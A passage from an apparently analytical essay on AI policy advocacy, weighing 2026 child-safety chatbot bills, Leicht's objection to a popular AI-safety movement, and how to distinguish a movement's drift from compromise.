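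Recent bills give some support to the warning. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that states have been passing protections for children and teenagers while action in Congress remains uncertain. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the bill as a framework for chatbot providers built around child safety, privacy and parental control. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that a month later Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm or have romantic interactions with children.

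Both Senate bills are bipartisan, but their remedies have little to do with frontier models. The sponsors may have wanted exactly these rules, and lawmakers could still go further, so the bills aren't proof that legislation has stalled.

The parents' campaign for New York's RAISE Act is the best example on the other side, and it shows that people who care about children will press for a frontier law. But the parents sent their letter after the legislature had passed the bill, so it doesn't show the process that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. In Utah, the frontier bill stalled while the chatbot bill moved ahead. A real test of the theory would be a chatbot law that lawmakers later extended to cover loss of control.

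The British institute provides some indirect support by showing that one agency can handle both kinds of danger. It now studies how to prevent AI-generated images of child abuse and how to keep AI systems under human control. However, it worked on frontier risks first and took on the crime team later, which is the reverse of the order in the theory.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. His main argument is that a movement's supporters commit themselves to specific demands, while the right demands on AI keep changing. If campaigners had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed amount of training compute, their demand would be unworkable by now. Changing it would look like a betrayal to people who had marched for it.

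Leicht adds that campaigners have no visible measure of success to guide changes in their demands. Road safety groups could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI fell last year. He expects a movement without such a measure to get stuck on outdated demands, or to give way to related causes with more popular appeal, such as hostility to technology companies or concern about the environment.

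If voters seem to want "AI regulation" in general, lawmakers can satisfy them with whatever rule is easiest to pass. Lawmakers have less reason to choose a particular safety policy the more loosely the movement's feelings are connected to it.

Leicht supports these claims mostly with analogies, so they are predictions more than findings. Events in 2026 fit some of them. Data center bans became the most successful AI demand at the ballot box, and the AI Policy Institute's figures suggest that most people who want such a ban would not trade it for AI guardrails. A movement can partly answer his first argument by asking for an agency with the power to update its tests, so that the demand stays the same while the technical details change.

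Leicht also worries that a movement's worst moments would damage the experts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) gives an example. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman later said he regretted the language.

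In the same article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gives the best reply to Leicht. McCoy argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that show up will shape what it passes. If that is right, staying out of coalitions won't stop other causes from crowding out loss of control, and it will leave nobody to ask Congress for a rule on it. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, makes a similar case for taking "side roads to get to the destination".

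Despite this dispute, Leicht and Trippenbach and colleagues both oppose a mass movement devoted narrowly to AI safety, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite Leicht in support. Leicht favors small organizations that each speak for one group or issue, such as labor or artists' copyright. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Such a group can win a narrow law without claiming to represent everyone who fears AI. They disagree about whether anyone should try to join these concerns into a single demand for wider rules. Leicht thinks the most popular concern would dominate, while Trippenbach and colleagues think that without a joint demand, separate victories would not combine into wider rules.

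### Telling drift from compromise

Evidence of drift lies in what a movement asks for after a bill passes, not in the bill's weakness, since nearly every law gives its supporters less than they asked for. Suppose a group demands testing before release, incident reporting and shutdown powers. It joins a children's coalition, and the legislature passes age checks and incident reporting. The group has compromised if it announces that testing and shutdown powers are still missing and returns with a bill on both. It has drifted if it next campaigns only for age checks in more states and endorses a legislator who voted against testing.

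A group can add a demand without drifting from its original ones. The Future of Life Institute signed a labor-led letter on AI legislation in 2026, but that would be drift only if workers' rights displaced its demands on catastrophic risk. Budgets and staff time are better evidence of drift than a list of endorsements, because a group can leave a demand on its website for years after it stops working on the issue.

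A group may also change its demands because it has learned something. For example, it would be sensible to drop a demand based on an outdated computing threshold, as in the case Leicht describes. To call a change drift, an observer would want to see that it followed a new alliance, that nothing about the technology explained it, and that similar groups without those allies kept the old demand. The strongest evidence would be a group supporting a bill that helps its allies but worsens the risk it was originally concerned about. The White House's offer of June 2026 would be such a test for any group that fears loss of control but campaigns on child protection.
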